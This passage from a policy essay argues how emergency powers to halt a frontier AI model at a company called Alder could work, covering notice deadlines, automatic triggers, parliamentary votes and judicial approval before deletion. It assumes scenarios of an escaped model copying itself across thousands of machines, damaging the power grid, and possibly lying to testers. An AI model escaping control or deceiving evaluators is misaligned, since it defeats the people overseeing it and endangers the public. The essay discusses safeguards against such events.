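These safeguards would not delay a halt, because nothing in the timetable happens before it. That addresses the usual objection that AI moves too fast for them, since an escaped model could copy itself to thousands of machines before a judge could review the order. If Alder had a central cut-off like OpenAI's, it could stop the model's output within a minute of the order. Everyone else finds out afterwards, and the safeguards limit only how long the minister can act without persuading anyone.

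Telling people within a day is also realistic. California already requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours, and the European Union's voluntary code allows two days for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

If even the minister would be too slow, an automatic system can trigger the halt. Chatham House wants emergency powers that begin automatically when defined conditions are met, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. An automatic system will sometimes be wrong, as American missile warning computers were in 1979, but a false alarm at Alder would waste only some computing time, and the company could restart from its last saved copy. The important decision is then which conditions trigger the halt, and parliament can debate that without time pressure.

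A harder problem arises if nobody understands what happened by day 14. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the testers doubt they could tell whether the model was lying. Restarting the run might be an irreversible mistake. But the minister needs only 51 votes to keep it stopped, and the party leaders have had the evidence for nearly two weeks. If most members still think the case is too weak, the minister's certainty does not justify overruling them.

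Parliament might be unable to meet, for example if the escaped model has damaged the power grid. Roy's bill would start the 30 days only when Congress could convene. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) found that 35 American state constitutions contain clauses, mostly modelled on a Cold War template, about keeping government going after a disaster. Courts have hardly ever interpreted these clauses, and Frazier wants states to clarify them before a disaster happens. Governments can also abuse an exception for when parliament cannot meet, as Serbia's did with its ban on gatherings during the pandemic. A court should therefore decide whether a meeting is impossible, and members should be able to vote remotely if it is.

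The argument from speed is strongest for a halt because a halt is easy to reverse. It is weaker for other steps a frightened minister might take, such as deleting Alder's model. Deletion could destroy years of work and the best evidence of whether the order was justified. The minister should need a judge's permission to delete the model, and a judge on call could decide within hours. If even that seemed too slow, the minister could act without permission and answer for it afterwards, as Gross proposed.
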